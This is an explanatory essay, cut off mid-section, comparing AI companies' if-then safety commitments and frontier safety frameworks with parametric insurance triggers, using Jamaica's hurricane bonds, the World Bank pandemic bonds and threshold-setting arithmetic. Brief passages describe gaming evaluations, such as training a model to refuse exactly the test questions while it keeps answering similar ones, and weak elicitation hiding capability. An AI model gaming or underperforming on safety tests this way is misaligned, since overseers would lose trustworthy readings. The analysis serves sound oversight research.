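# Pre-Specified, Externally Measured Triggers in AI Safety Commitments

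## What a trigger fixed in advance is, and why parties use one

A trigger fixed in advance is a condition that the parties to a promise write down before anyone knows whether it will be met, along with the response required if it is. Insurers use such conditions to decide when cover against storms or earthquakes pays out. In AI, the usual form is the if-then commitment, under which a developer whose model has a certain capability must have certain protections in place or delay the model. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gave an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank. In his example, a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then release it only in a way that reliably prevents determined users from getting that help. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the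 numbers that let whoever holds them run it, well enough that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. If the developer cannot meet both conditions, it should not release or even store the model until it can.

### The five parts

A complete trigger has an index, a threshold, a measurer, a response, and a rule for disputes and missing data.

The index is the quantity that someone measures. In the weapons example, it is the chance that a person with the model's help would succeed in making and releasing such a weapon. Karnofsky specifies a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. Nobody can measure that chance directly, because doing so would mean having people try to make weapons. He lists substitutes, from the realistic and expensive to the rough and cheap. Testers could set volunteers laboratory tasks with a pathogen that poses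 similar difficulties but does not spread between humans. They could have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel, see where the novices get stuck, and build automated tests from the transcripts. Or they could ask the model questions in biology and chemistry, which was the most common practice when he wrote. Answering questions is easier than the real task, so a model that does badly is probably well short of the danger, but a good score is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous.

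The threshold is the value at which the index counts as crossed. Karnofsky suggests a chance of success above 10 percent. He does not specify how much damage makes a weapon catastrophic, but offers the Covid-19 pandemic's estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths as one reference point. Because the tests are rough, he would allow a buffer, requiring the protections once results suggest that the capability is near.

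The measurer is whoever takes the reading, and it is external when it is independent of the parties the trigger binds. Karnofsky's sample commitment does not name a measurer. He discusses the matter separately, under enforcement, and expects the long-run success of such commitments to depend on whether qualified outside auditors emerge and whether regulation comes to back them.

The response is what must happen after a threshold is crossed, and it needs its own test. Phrases such as "reliably fail" and "highly unlikely" are only judgements until someone has tried and failed to break the safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, therefore treat an if-then promise as a pair of thresholds, one for the danger and one for the protection that must match it.

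The remaining part is a rule for who decides when two readings disagree and what applies when there is no reading. A hurricane can destroy the gauge meant to record it. An AI test can be inconclusive, or it can give a low score because the testers put too little effort into elicitation, which means getting the model to show the most it can do. Without an agreed rule, the party that the response would burden can treat a missing reading as a safe one. This matters a good deal for AI because, as Karnofsky concedes, testers will probably never be able to completely rule out a dangerous capability.

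### Why parties fix it beforehand

People who disagree about the future can still agree in advance on a condition for acting. Painter (2025), policy director of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, makes this case in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. He argues that people who think such capabilities are remote or imaginary have little reason to object, because if they are right, the commitment requires almost nothing of anyone. People who expect the capabilities soon get a response already planned.

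The comparison is imperfect because an AI company that writes an if-then commitment knows who will bear the burden. It is uncertain only about when, and about whether a rival will bear the same burden. That uncertainty shrinks as models approach the threshold, which is a reason both to settle the terms early and to doubt that they will survive. *Conditional Recall* (2025), a paper on commitment devices, cites the economist Thomas Schelling's point that a party can gain by limiting its own options. The gain depends on others believing that the party will keep its word, and reputation enforces a promise only where outsiders can accurately monitor compliance.

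A trigger also saves time. *NatPar* (2026) explains that index insurance replaces loss adjustment, the insurer's inspection of the actual damage, with a formula applied to an observable quantity. Passing legislation can cause a similar delay. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, warned that if lawmakers wait for a dangerous capability to appear and then need another 24 months to pass a law, the law may come too late. The time saved depends on the test. Karnofsky notes that the more realistic laboratory experiments take significant calendar time, so a developer with a response ready may still have to wait for the result.

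An outsider can also verify a wind speed, or a score on an agreed test, more easily than a company's opinion that its risks are acceptable. Buyers of catastrophe bonds, who lose money when a specified disaster strikes, generally favour triggers based on physical measurements for this reason, according to *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (2026). Such triggers are transparent and leave less room for moral hazard, the danger that a party protected against a loss takes less care to limit it. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit standard lets observers compare later versions against it and notice any quiet weakening.

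Painter also reports that company leaders hire for security work once they see that leaving it unfinished could delay the next model. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, saying something similar. Both men promoted the idea and Anthropic had adopted it, so this is testimony from supporters, but it is plausible.

Despite these advantages, a trigger fixed in advance has two permanent weaknesses. One is basis risk, the risk that the index doesn't match the harm. *When Indemnity Insurance Fails* (2025) gives the example of insurance that pays based on wind speed instead of the loss itself, so a slow, wet storm may ruin a house without reaching the threshold. The other is gaming, which means changing the index's value, its definition or who measures it without changing what it should track. If a developer's threshold is a score on a fixed list of dangerous questions,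 the developer could train its model to refuse exactly those questions, and the score would improve while the model went on answering others like them. Reducing one weakness tends to worsen the other. A catastrophe bond that pays according to the sponsor's actual losses has the least basis risk, but it brings back the moral hazard that a physical measurement limits.

### From the first policies to a count of twelve

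By Painter's account, METR, then called ARC Evals, formulated the request to companies in early 2023 with advisers including the researcher Paul Christiano. It asked each developer to name the capabilities it could not yet handle safely and the conditions under which it would stop. The first company policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), took effect on 19 September of that year. It covered only catastrophes directly caused by a model and impossible without it, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A week later, METR set out the idea publicly in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). From the start, METR also wanted to know how stakeholders could verify that a developer was carrying out its policy, and where third parties could criticise it.

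OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks of their own, and in May 2024 the idea became an international pledge, signed by sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that each company undertook to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, to assess whether its models had breached them, and to explain how it had chosen them. The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that in the extreme case a company would not develop or deploy a model at all. Governments were to have a say in the thresholds "as appropriate", but the companies themselves would assess whether the remaining risk was below the thresholds, and would go ahead only if they found that it was.

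Four more companies signed later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) counted twelve signatories that had published policies, in both its March and December editions. METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists the other eight. Six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

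### What the twelve policies filled in

METR's December comparison sorts the policies by nine common elements. The table lists the relevant elements alongside the five parts of a trigger.

| Part | Element in METR's comparison | Policies with it | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Full elicitation during tests | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Index | Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
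| Threshold | Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Measurer | Accountability, internal or external | 12 | None |
| Response | Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Response | Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Response | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Response | Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Disputes and missing data | No such element | | |

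METR checked whether each element was present. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, also scored how firmly and precisely each company had written it. They scored the same twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34 percent. The standard was deliberately demanding, and they scored documents, so a company with good practices but a thin policy would score badly.

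Most of the thresholds are stated in words, not numbers. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for quantifying them, and a typical phrase is "meaningful uplift", with no indication of how much is meaningful. The numbers that companies did commit to often determined only when to test. Anthropic would run a full assessment once a model had four times the effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) of the last one it had fully assessed, or after six months of improvements in elicitation. Naver would test every quarter, and sooner if performance rose sixfold. Magic, a small developer of coding models, would build a complete set of danger tests once its models passed 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

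Numerical thresholds tied directly to danger or release are less common. OpenAI set one for AI that speeds up AI research, which is met when a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark, and only if it was dishonest less than half the time on the MASK test. The MASK threshold is exact and easy to check, but a model that lied in 49 out of 100 cases would meet it. Precision helps outsiders see whether a company has kept to its threshold without ensuring that the threshold is set at the right level.

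Every company described safeguards as part of its response, but promises to stop were looser. Microsoft committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not sufficiently mitigate a risk. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than half marks for a clear commitment to halt. Some of the wording has since changed, and METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy later than the one compared here.

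Companies have only partial rules for missing data. If Magic's models passed the coding threshold before its danger tests were ready, it would halt further development until they were, so the developer would bear the burden of the missing result. By contrast, G42, an Abu Dhabi company, would presume its own model to be below a danger threshold if it scored lower on public benchmarks than an outside model that was definitely below that threshold. Companies mostly settle disputes internally. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advises and the chief executive or a delegate decides, though the board can reverse the decision.

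The largest gap is in who does the measuring. METR found accountability provisions in all twelve policies, but that category includes staff complaint channels and reports to the board as well as outside scrutiny. Magic's own engineers run its tests. Amazon's testers report to its senior leadership, and Cohere's chief scientist makes the final decision on whether a product is safe. OpenAI offered outside evaluation of a model's capabilities only if it judged that a release warranted deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the company had run its tests without checking whether it had interpreted the results correctly. G42 made the strongest written commitment, to annual external audits of its compliance, and scored 90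 percent for it, though SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

None of the twelve companies scored above 25 percent for letting outsiders vet its test methods. Anthropic scored highest for having outsiders repeat the tests, at 50 percent, though this was at the company's discretion. All twelve scored zero on a commitment to let external evaluators write their reports without interference. Painter observed in early 2025 that, as a result, companies could publish detailed results that no qualified outsider had examined, and a loose exploration of what a model can do could pass for proof that it was below the threshold. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) proposes a more modest remedy than an external measurer, which is to record for each evaluation who conducted it, what access they had, whether anyone managed their conflicts of interest, and which materials others can inspect.

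## How insurers build a trigger: parametric cover and catastrophe bonds

Insurers have had to specify in writing who takes a measurement and what applies if there is none, because a single reading can move a hundred million dollars from one party to another. AI companies mostly leave both questions open. Insurers specify these terms most fully in parametric contracts, which pay according to a physical measurement, such as air pressure or earthquake magnitude, regardless of the buyer's actual losses. The design is about thirty years old. Artemis' *Parametrics*, from a trade publication that covers catastrophe bonds, reports that the first such bonds, in the 1990s, used boxes and concentric rings around a location, each with a different threshold.

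### The parts of a parametric bond

In a catastrophe bond, investors hand over a sum for a few years and earn interest on it. If a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of the money to the sponsor, the party that bought the protection.

The money for a catastrophe bond's payout is in place before the storm, so nobody has to raise it afterwards. Usually a special-purpose insurer, a company that exists only to carry out such deals, holds the investors' cash in trust. *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*, by the actuary Xuan You, notes that these companies are fully collateralised and protected from anyone else's bankruptcy. For Jamaica's first bond, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), the World Bank's main lending arm, instead owes investors their principal itself, according to its *Prospectus Supplement* (2021). A separate agreement obliges it to pay Jamaica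 whatever amount the investors lose. An if-then commitment has no equivalent deposit, since the developer keeps control of the model it has promised to hold back.

Next, the contract names a data source. Jamaica's bond uses the US National Hurricane Center's "b-deck" file, a running record of each storm's position and central pressure. The b-deck is available very soon after a storm, whereas older bonds relied on data that, as Artemis reported, took weeks or months to become final and was sometimes revised by forecasters.

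The contract then divides the map into zones and gives each zone its own threshold. A storm's central pressure falls as it strengthens, so a threshold of 950 millibars means the bond pays at 950 or less. Bond documents give the annual chance that the bond starts to pay, called the attachment probability, and the annual chance that it pays out in full, called the exhaustion probability.

A calculation agent applies the formula. According to a case study of the 2021 bond by World Bank staff, Jamaica sends the agent a notice after a storm, and the agent works out the payment from the storm's track and pressure without assessing any damage. For the 2021 and 2024 bonds the agent was AIR Worldwide, a firm that models catastrophe risk. AIR had to use the reported figures and had no duty to check them. Its report was final unless someone gave the bank written notice of a manifest error within three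 business days of publication. AIR was on neither side of the trade, but it had also modelled the odds on which investors relied, and the bank had agreed to indemnify it against certain claims.

The last terms cover missing data and time. IBRD warned investors that data might be unreliable or unavailable, and its terms allow for an "extension event", which postpones repayment and keeps the money available after the bond's planned end. Calculation usually takes weeks. After a typhoon hit the Philippines in December 2021, the Philippine treasury had asked by 22 December for a calculation, and Artemis reported the result on 24 January.

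### One payout, with invented numbers

Suppose a government sponsors a $100 million bond with a single zone. Payment starts at 950 millibars, where the government receives 30 percent of the principal, and is complete at 910. Between those values the payout rises in a straight line. If *p* is the lowest pressure recorded while the storm's centre is in the zone, then

payout = $100 million × [30% + 70% × (950 − *p*) / 40]

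| Lowest pressure in the zone | Share of principal | Payout |
|---|---|---|
| 951 millibars | 0% | Nothing |
| 950 millibars | 30% | $30 million |
| 930 millibars | 65% | $65 million |
| 910 millibars | 100% | $100 million |
| 895 millibars | 100% | $100 million |

The first millibar past the threshold pays $30 million, and each one after it adds $1.75 million. An instrument that reads two millibars too high would cost the government $3.5 million in the middle of the scale, but the whole $30 million at the threshold. A scale that started at zero would avoid this jump but would pay very little for a storm just past the threshold. Other bonds have several jumps. Artemis reported that one of Mexico's pays 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of principal, depending on an earthquake's location and strength.

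The invented contract also needs clauses for missing readings and late reports. If the named agency publishes no reading for the hours when the storm was in the zone, the agent uses a second named agency. If neither has a reading, the agent fills the gap by drawing a straight line between the last reading before it and the first one after it. The agent must report within 15 business days of the government's notice, and a named substitute takes over if it misses the deadline. These clauses are not difficult to write before a storm, because neither side knows yet whom a missing reading would favour.

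### Four kinds of trigger

Catastrophe bonds use four types of trigger, one of which is parametric. The most traditional is the indemnity trigger, under which the bond pays once the sponsor's own claims from a disaster pass a set amount. An industry-loss trigger uses the total losses of all insurers, as reported by a third party. With a modelled-loss trigger, the agent enters the facts of the event into a catastrophe model that the parties have fixed beforehand, and the bond pays based on the calculated loss.

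| Trigger | Speed | Cost of checking | Room for gaming | Basis risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own loss | Slow, since claims must settle | High, since someone must inspect losses | Most, since the sponsor handles the claims | Least |
| Industry loss | Months, while the third party gathers figures | Moderate, and shared across the market | Little, unless one insurer dominates the total | Moderate, since one insurer's losses differ from the market's |
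| Modelled loss | Days to weeks | Moderate, and most of it falls before the event | Little afterwards, more in the choice of model | Moderate, and as large as the model's errors |
| Parametric | Days to weeks | Low where a public agency already measures | Least, if neither side can influence the reading | Most |

Design can shift these tendencies. A parametric contract with many small zones can track losses better than a crude model. A modelled loss also depends heavily on the choice of model. AIR conceded in the 2021 prospectus that other credible models could give materially different results.

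Some buyers use hybrid contracts, which pay on a parametric trigger but still require proof that the buyer lost something (Garcia Ocampo and Lopez Moreira, 2024, *Uncertain waters*). Regulators in the United States ask for such proof, whatever the size of the loss, and have accepted drone footage and text messages from customers. The requirement prevents the most obvious kind of false trigger, a payment to someone who lost nothing, and adds little delay. However, a buyer whose house is ruined still gets no payment if the reading falls just short of the threshold.

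AI thresholds fall at different points on this range. Training compute is close to a parametric index because it is a physical quantity that doesn't directly measure harm. A capability test resembles a modelled loss, because someone must decide in advance how a score translates into danger. A company's own judgement that its remaining risk is acceptable corresponds to the sponsor's own loss. Both concern the outcome that matters, but both are reported by a party with a stake in the result.

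### Jamaica's bond and two hurricanes

Jamaica's first parametric bond, for $185 million, ran from 2021 to the end of 2023. Donors paid for the cover, and the bond never paid out. The government financed the replacement itself, which covered $150 million over four hurricane seasons. According to the World Bank (2024), fifteen investors bought it in return for a risk margin of 7 percent a year on top of a money-market rate. The margin cost Jamaica about $10.5 million a year. Artemis' *IBRD CAR Jamaica 2024* puts the modelled chance of some payment at 2.34 percent a year, or roughly 9 percent over four seasons, and the expected annual loss to investors at 1.5 percent of principal.

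The zone rules were those of the grid just described, in which nineteen boxes covered the island and the waters around it, each with its own pressure threshold. If a storm's centre passed through a box while its pressure was at or below that box's threshold, the bond paid out on a linear scale from 30 to 100 percent of principal. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026), which summarises the successor bond, uses "below" where accounts of the 2024 bond use "at or below". The difference hardly matters in a summary, but in the 2024 contract it would have determined whether a storm exactly at the threshold triggered a $45 million payout or none.

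Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica in early July 2024, damaging buildings and infrastructure along the southern coast and crops in several of the main farming parishes. Artemis' *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe* put the central pressure at 959 millibars when the storm was closest, then 961, then 965. The bond paid nothing, because the storm's centre crossed two of the bond's boxes where the pressure had to be 950 or lower and 940 or lower. The next box to the north had a threshold of 960, so the same storm on a slightly more northerly track would probably have triggered at least the minimum payment.

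Other accounts differ on how close the bond came to paying out. Insurance Journal's *Catastrophe Bonds Dodge Losses After Beryl Hits Jamaica* (2024) reports that the fund manager Plenum, which held the bond, counted six boxes crossed instead of two, but agreed that the pressure was too high in all of them. Robert Muir-Wood of Moody's said that the reading was one or two millibars too high in one or two zones, which is hard to reconcile with Artemis's early and unofficial figures. Nobody disputed the result. This is a strength of the design, because people who disagreed about the details, and about whether the outcome was fair, could all check that no payout was due.

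The World Bank and its critics disagreed about whether catastrophe bond triggers are fair. Ahmed and Rambarran's *World Bank should course-correct for more flexible CAT bond trigger conditions* (2024) was written for the V20, a group of finance ministers from countries vulnerable to climate change. It objected that hard, narrow conditions protect investors and leave the country exposed, and that widespread damage can fail to meet the exact condition in any one geographic box. It called on the World Bank to add "soft" triggers such as a declared state of emergency, which the bank already uses in one of its credit lines. The bank's officials responded in Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond, delivering a big win* (2024). George Richardson said that a bond that paid more often would cost more. Michael Bennett said that catastrophe bonds are meant for rare disasters and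 that their terms, including the parameter that triggers payment, had been plain from the start.

Both sides have a point, but the soft trigger is the weaker proposal for this contract because the government that would receive the money also declares the emergency, and investors would charge for that. Such discretion is less of a problem in a credit line, because the borrower has to repay. Jamaica also had protection beyond the bond. CCRIF, the Caribbean governments' shared insurance pool, paid the country about $26.6 million for Beryl under policies with lower thresholds. Conor Meenan of the Centre for Disaster Protection, a London research organisation, judged that Jamaica's arrangements as a whole gave it enough funds, according to Artemis' *Jamaica’s disaster insurance funds sufficient for Beryl despite no cat bond payout*.

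Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica directly on 28 October 2025. Its central pressure was 892 millibars at landfall and about 921 when it left the north coast. According to Insurance Insider ILS's *The World Bank*, a pressure of 900 millibars or below meant a total loss for investors. On the Friday before landfall, investors had priced in a loss of about $45 million, the minimum payout, but the forecast then worsened. The World Bank (2025) announced on 7 November that AIR had confirmed the full $150 million payout, using the pressure and path that the National Hurricane Center reported. The bank counted nine days from landfall to confirmation, and Jamaica had the money by December.

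One miss and one payment are little evidence of whether the price was right. Jamaica had paid about $16 million for roughly a year and a half of cover and received $150 million, but its premiums were more than four times the average payout implied by the modelled odds. That is a normal price for transferring a rare, ruinous loss. The two storms are better evidence of how the trigger works. It distinguished a near miss from a direct hit, as the contract required, and released the money without a dispute over damage.

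Jamaica renewed its cover in May 2026, for $200 million. Each year, the new bond has a 3.86 percent chance of paying something and a 1.08 percent chance of paying everything. Its risk margin is 6.75 percent, slightly lower than before. On these figures, the new bond is more likely to pay than the old one, but a different firm, Moody's RMS, did the modelling, so the odds are not strictly comparable with those of 2024. Richardson's trade-off holds at any given time, but the price of cover also depends on how many investors want to sell it, and there were 25 this time.

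### What supervisors require of an index

The World Bank and two investment banks help a government buying a bond to examine the index, but a household or small business buying parametric cover has only the insurer and, if there is one, the insurance supervisor. In mid-2024, Garcia Ocampo and Lopez Moreira, of the Bank for International Settlements and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, surveyed 12 supervisory authorities and seven market participants about this smaller cover.

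For them, an index must be objective, correlate with the buyer's loss and come from a third party that is neither the insurer nor the insured. It should also be:

- fortuitous, so that neither side can predict or bring about the event
- possible to model, so that someone can estimate how often it will cross the threshold
- promptly available from the reporting agency

This good practice is rarely a legal requirement. Most of the authorities had no specific rules on indices and let insurers choose their own, and only a few had tools for checking whether a payout trigger was accurate.

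Chile has gone furthest in drafting rules for these triggers. Its regulator's September 2024 draft lists the permitted risks and the variables for each, such as the Richter or Mercalli scale for earthquakes and burned area for fires. For every product, an actuary or technical manager must sign a report that names the index and the area it covers and shows a causal link between the index and the likely damage. The insurer must keep the report available for inspection. Once the rules are final, an insurer must submit any new index to the regulator for evaluation before using it. The common elements of AI safety policies include nothing like this signed report, though developers could easily adopt one. It would name the test and the danger the test stands for, and a responsible person would sign the evidence that the test results track that danger.

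There is less checking after the event. No authority reported regular third-party audits of payouts, and no insurer reported external audits of how well its payout structure worked. Most firms verify the data provider's track record to keep their indices reliable, while review by independent experts was the least common method. A pilot scheme in the Indian state of Nagaland shows that a data source independent of both parties can still be wrong. Heavy rain and floods produced no payment, and an investigation found that the satellite data behind the thresholds differed significantly from conditions on the ground and from the national weather service's figures.

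The survey covers a dozen jurisdictions and leaves out farm insurance and bonds, so it does not describe the whole market. It still shows that finance has not solved the problem of external measurement. Parametric insurance works well where a public agency was already measuring the hazard for its own reasons, but without such an agency insurers have much the same difficulties as AI companies.

### Triggers for software failures

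Insurers sell parametric cover for software failures, though no public agency measures these as the National Hurricane Center measures storms. Garcia Ocampo and Lopez Moreira list cover for business interruption after a cyber attack among the newer products, and power outages and loss of phone signal among the possible indices. Beazley, a London insurer, placed the first cyber catastrophe bond in January 2023, for $45 million, with a trigger tied to its own claims. Hannover Re, a German reinsurer, followed with a $13.75 million parametric bond against cloud outages. Outages suit a parametric trigger because an outside monitoring firm can time how long a cloud company's servers in a region fail to respond. But the duration is a poor guide to any one customer's loss, since the same outage may harm some businesses far more than others.

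Bermuda's special-purpose insurers support about 85 percent of the world market in catastrophe bonds and similar securities, but they may write only reinsurance, and only for a few kinds of client, such as highly rated insurers and government pools. You reports that in January 2026 Bermuda's regulator proposed a new class of parametric insurer that could sell directly to governments and sophisticated companies, and listed cyber among the emerging risks that such cover might address. If adopted, the rules would allow a technology company to sponsor a parametric deal without an insurer or development bank in between.

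Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil have published a proposal for catastrophe bonds covering extreme AI risks. The supervisors' criteria would make the trigger hard to draft. Neither training compute nor a capability score is fortuitous, because the developer decides how large a model to train and when to test it. A developer that stood to collect on such an index could deliberately trigger the payment. An insurance trigger for AI would therefore have to rest on an event that the developer is trying to avoid, such as a theft of model weights or an attack that causes a stated amount of damage. A safety commitment can use compute or capability because crossing the threshold burdens the developer instead of paying it. The developer therefore gains by staying below the threshold, or by appearing to.

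Modelling is the other obstacle. AIR had historical storm catalogues to work from, so it could estimate Jamaica's odds to a hundredth of a percent, though the estimate was still uncertain. Catastrophes caused by AI have no comparable record, so investors would have to price a bond largely on expert judgement and would probably charge a good deal for the uncertainty.

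## When the measure and the harm come apart

Hurricane Beryl damaged Jamaica without reaching the threshold of the country's bond, so the bond paid nothing. A trigger can also fail in the opposite way by requiring a response when there is no harm. These two failures and the two cases in which the index and the harm agree make four possible outcomes.

| | Harm present | Harm absent |
|---|---|---|
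| Index reaches the threshold | Correct response | False trigger |
| Index stays short of it | Missed trigger | Correctly no response |

The miss rate is the share of harmful cases in which the index stays below the threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which it reaches the threshold. If harm is rare, even a trigger with a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections, because there are so many more harmless cases.

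### Where to put the threshold

For an index that rises with the danger, the expected cost of a threshold *t* is

cost(*t*) = (cost of a miss × probability of harm with the index below *t*) + (cost of a false alarm × probability of no harm with the index at or above *t*)

A higher threshold means more misses and fewer false alarms. At the best threshold, a small move in either direction raises the expected loss from one kind of error as much as it lowers the expected loss from the other.

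Suppose that one AI system in ten is dangerous, and that dangerous systems score an average of 70 on a test while safe ones average 50. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Missing a dangerous system does 20 times as much harm as holding back a safe one (a false alarm). The table shows the results for 1,000 systems, with total harm measured in false alarms and calculated from unrounded rates.

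| Threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Dangerous systems missed | Safe systems held back | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 50% | 2 | 450 | 496 |
| 56 | 8% | 27% | 8 | 247 | 408 |
| 60 | 16% | 16% | 16 | 143 | 460 |
| 65 | 31% | 7% | 31 | 60 | 677 |

The obvious choice is 60, halfway between the two averages, but the best threshold is about 56. When both groups have the same spread, the exact value is

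best *t* = midpoint + (variance ÷ gap between the averages) × ln[(share safe × cost of a false alarm) ÷ (share dangerous × cost of a miss)]

which here is 60 + 5 × ln(0.9 ÷ 2), or 56.0. At that threshold, only about a quarter of the systems that meet the trigger are dangerous. A well-placed trigger will therefore look overcautious to the developers it binds, most of whom will be right that their own system was safe.

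The best threshold depends heavily on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm and on what share of systems are dangerous, and no test measures either. If a miss were 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold would be about 44, lower than the average score of a safe system, and the trigger would hold back 71 percent of safe systems. If a miss were still 20 times as bad but only one system in 100 were dangerous, the best threshold would be 68, and the trigger would miss 42 percent of the dangerous ones. Two people could therefore accept every test result and still disagree by more than 20 points about where to set the threshold. A false alarm loses the developer time and sales, while most of the harm from a miss falls on the public, so a developer that sets its own threshold has a reason to set it high.

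Making the index more precise reduces the total loss much more than adjusting the threshold. Moving the threshold from 60 to 56 cuts the loss by 11 percent. If the index had a standard deviation of 5 instead of 10, the best threshold would be 59 and the loss would fall from 408 to about 60.

### Using two indices

Parties can also combine two imperfect indices. Suppose each index misses 20 percent of dangerous systems and flags 10 percent of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If a flag from either index meets the trigger, a dangerous system goes undetected only when both miss it, which happens 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The false-alarm rate rises to 19 percent, because either index can wrongly flag a safe system. If both must flag the system, the miss rate is 36 percent and the false-alarm rate is 1 percent.

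Errors are rarely independent. For example, two question banks written by the same team and run with the same weak elicitation tend to underrate the same systems. The table also gives the rates for errors with a correlation of 0.5, using the costs and the one-in-ten share of dangerous systems from the earlier example.

| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Total cost per 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
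| One index alone | 20% | 10% | 490 |
| Either, independent errors | 4% | 19% | 251 |
| Either, correlated errors | 12% | 14.5% | 371 |
| Both, independent errors | 36% | 1% | 729 |
| Both, correlated errors | 28% | 5.5% | 610 |

If the indices' errors are perfectly correlated, the two rules give the same rates as one index alone, and the second test adds only expense. A second index is therefore most useful when it relies on different data and different people. Requiring both indices makes sense when false alarms are the main worry. If a miss were no worse than a false alarm, the "both" rule with independent errors would be the best option in the table.

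### Seven conditions at once: the pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank issued bonds that required several conditions to hold together. They were meant to get money to poor countries early in an epidemic, after slow international help during the Ebola outbreak of 2014. Investors put up $320 million, and swaps, contracts that worked like insurance policies, added $105 million. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus:

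- at least 250 cases
- at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the bank
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20 percent of cases
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- at least 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak
- exponential growth in cases across the eligible countries

Meenan's *The future of pandemic financing* counts seven conditions for a payout. Each guarded against paying for an outbreak that would stay small or was already fading, but each also added a chance of missing a real emergency. If each condition failed independently in 5 percent of real emergencies, the trigger would miss about 30 percent of them.

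The World Bank's pandemic bonds were inspired by Ebola, but they did not pay out for the epidemic that began in 2018 and killed almost 2,300 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo. According to Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*, deaths in Congo had passed the level for a 30 percent payout on the riskier bonds by December 2018, and the level for 60 percent by the following June. However, the terms also required at least 20 deaths in each of two countries, as Alloway (2020) reports in *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped*, and almost all the deaths were in Congo.

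Covid-19 was slow to meet the trigger. On 9 April 2020, a month after the World Health Organization had called the outbreak a pandemic, the calculation agent AIR Worldwide reported that the growth condition had not yet been met. Gulf Times noted that more than 100,000 people had died by then. The growth figure covered all eligible countries together, including China, where new cases had fallen sharply, and Artemis suggested that this may have kept the figure down. A second report, dated 16 April, found that the condition had been met from 31 March. The insurance then paid $195.84 million, the most it could pay for a coronavirus, and the recipient countries had received all of it by the end of September.

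By case count, this was early, since the world's poorest countries had only 4,653 recorded cases, or 0.62 percent of the global total, when the last condition was met. Meenan replies that those cases came from 59 countries, so signs of a severe crisis were visible sooner. He sees a reason for the 12-week window, because early case counts fluctuate and a shorter window would have made false triggers more likely. But he also concludes that the bonds might easily not have paid out at all if the case reports had been slightly different.

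The table of four outcomes leaves out time, so it counts Covid-19 as a correct response. When a response is meant to contain something early, crossing the threshold late can result in much of the same damage as never crossing it. The cost formula can account for this if the parties count a case as a miss whenever the index has not reached the threshold by the last date when the response would still help.

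Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, told Alloway that the triggers had to be late and complex to make a payout less likely. A less likely payout makes cover cheaper, but Meenan doubts that investors asked for the growth condition and thinks its complexity may have led them to charge more. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums, and the World Bank did not renew the cover when it expired in July 2020.

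### The wrong maize in Malawi

In 2015 Malawi bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union whose insurance company covers member governments. The policy cost $4.7 million and could pay up to $30 million. Its index came from a model that compared satellite estimates of rainfall with the water needs of a reference crop, used data on poverty and vulnerability to estimate how many people a shortfall would affect, and calculated the cost of helping them. The policy would pay if the model's estimate exceeded 1.39 million affected people.

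Drought ruined the 2016 harvest, and in April the president declared a state of emergency. In May the government and UN agencies assessed 6.5 million people as needing food aid. The model estimated 20,594 and placed them in the centre of the country, although the south was worst hit. These figures come from *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for ActionAid, a campaign group that opposes this kind of insurance. However, the insurer's own account agrees on the main cause.

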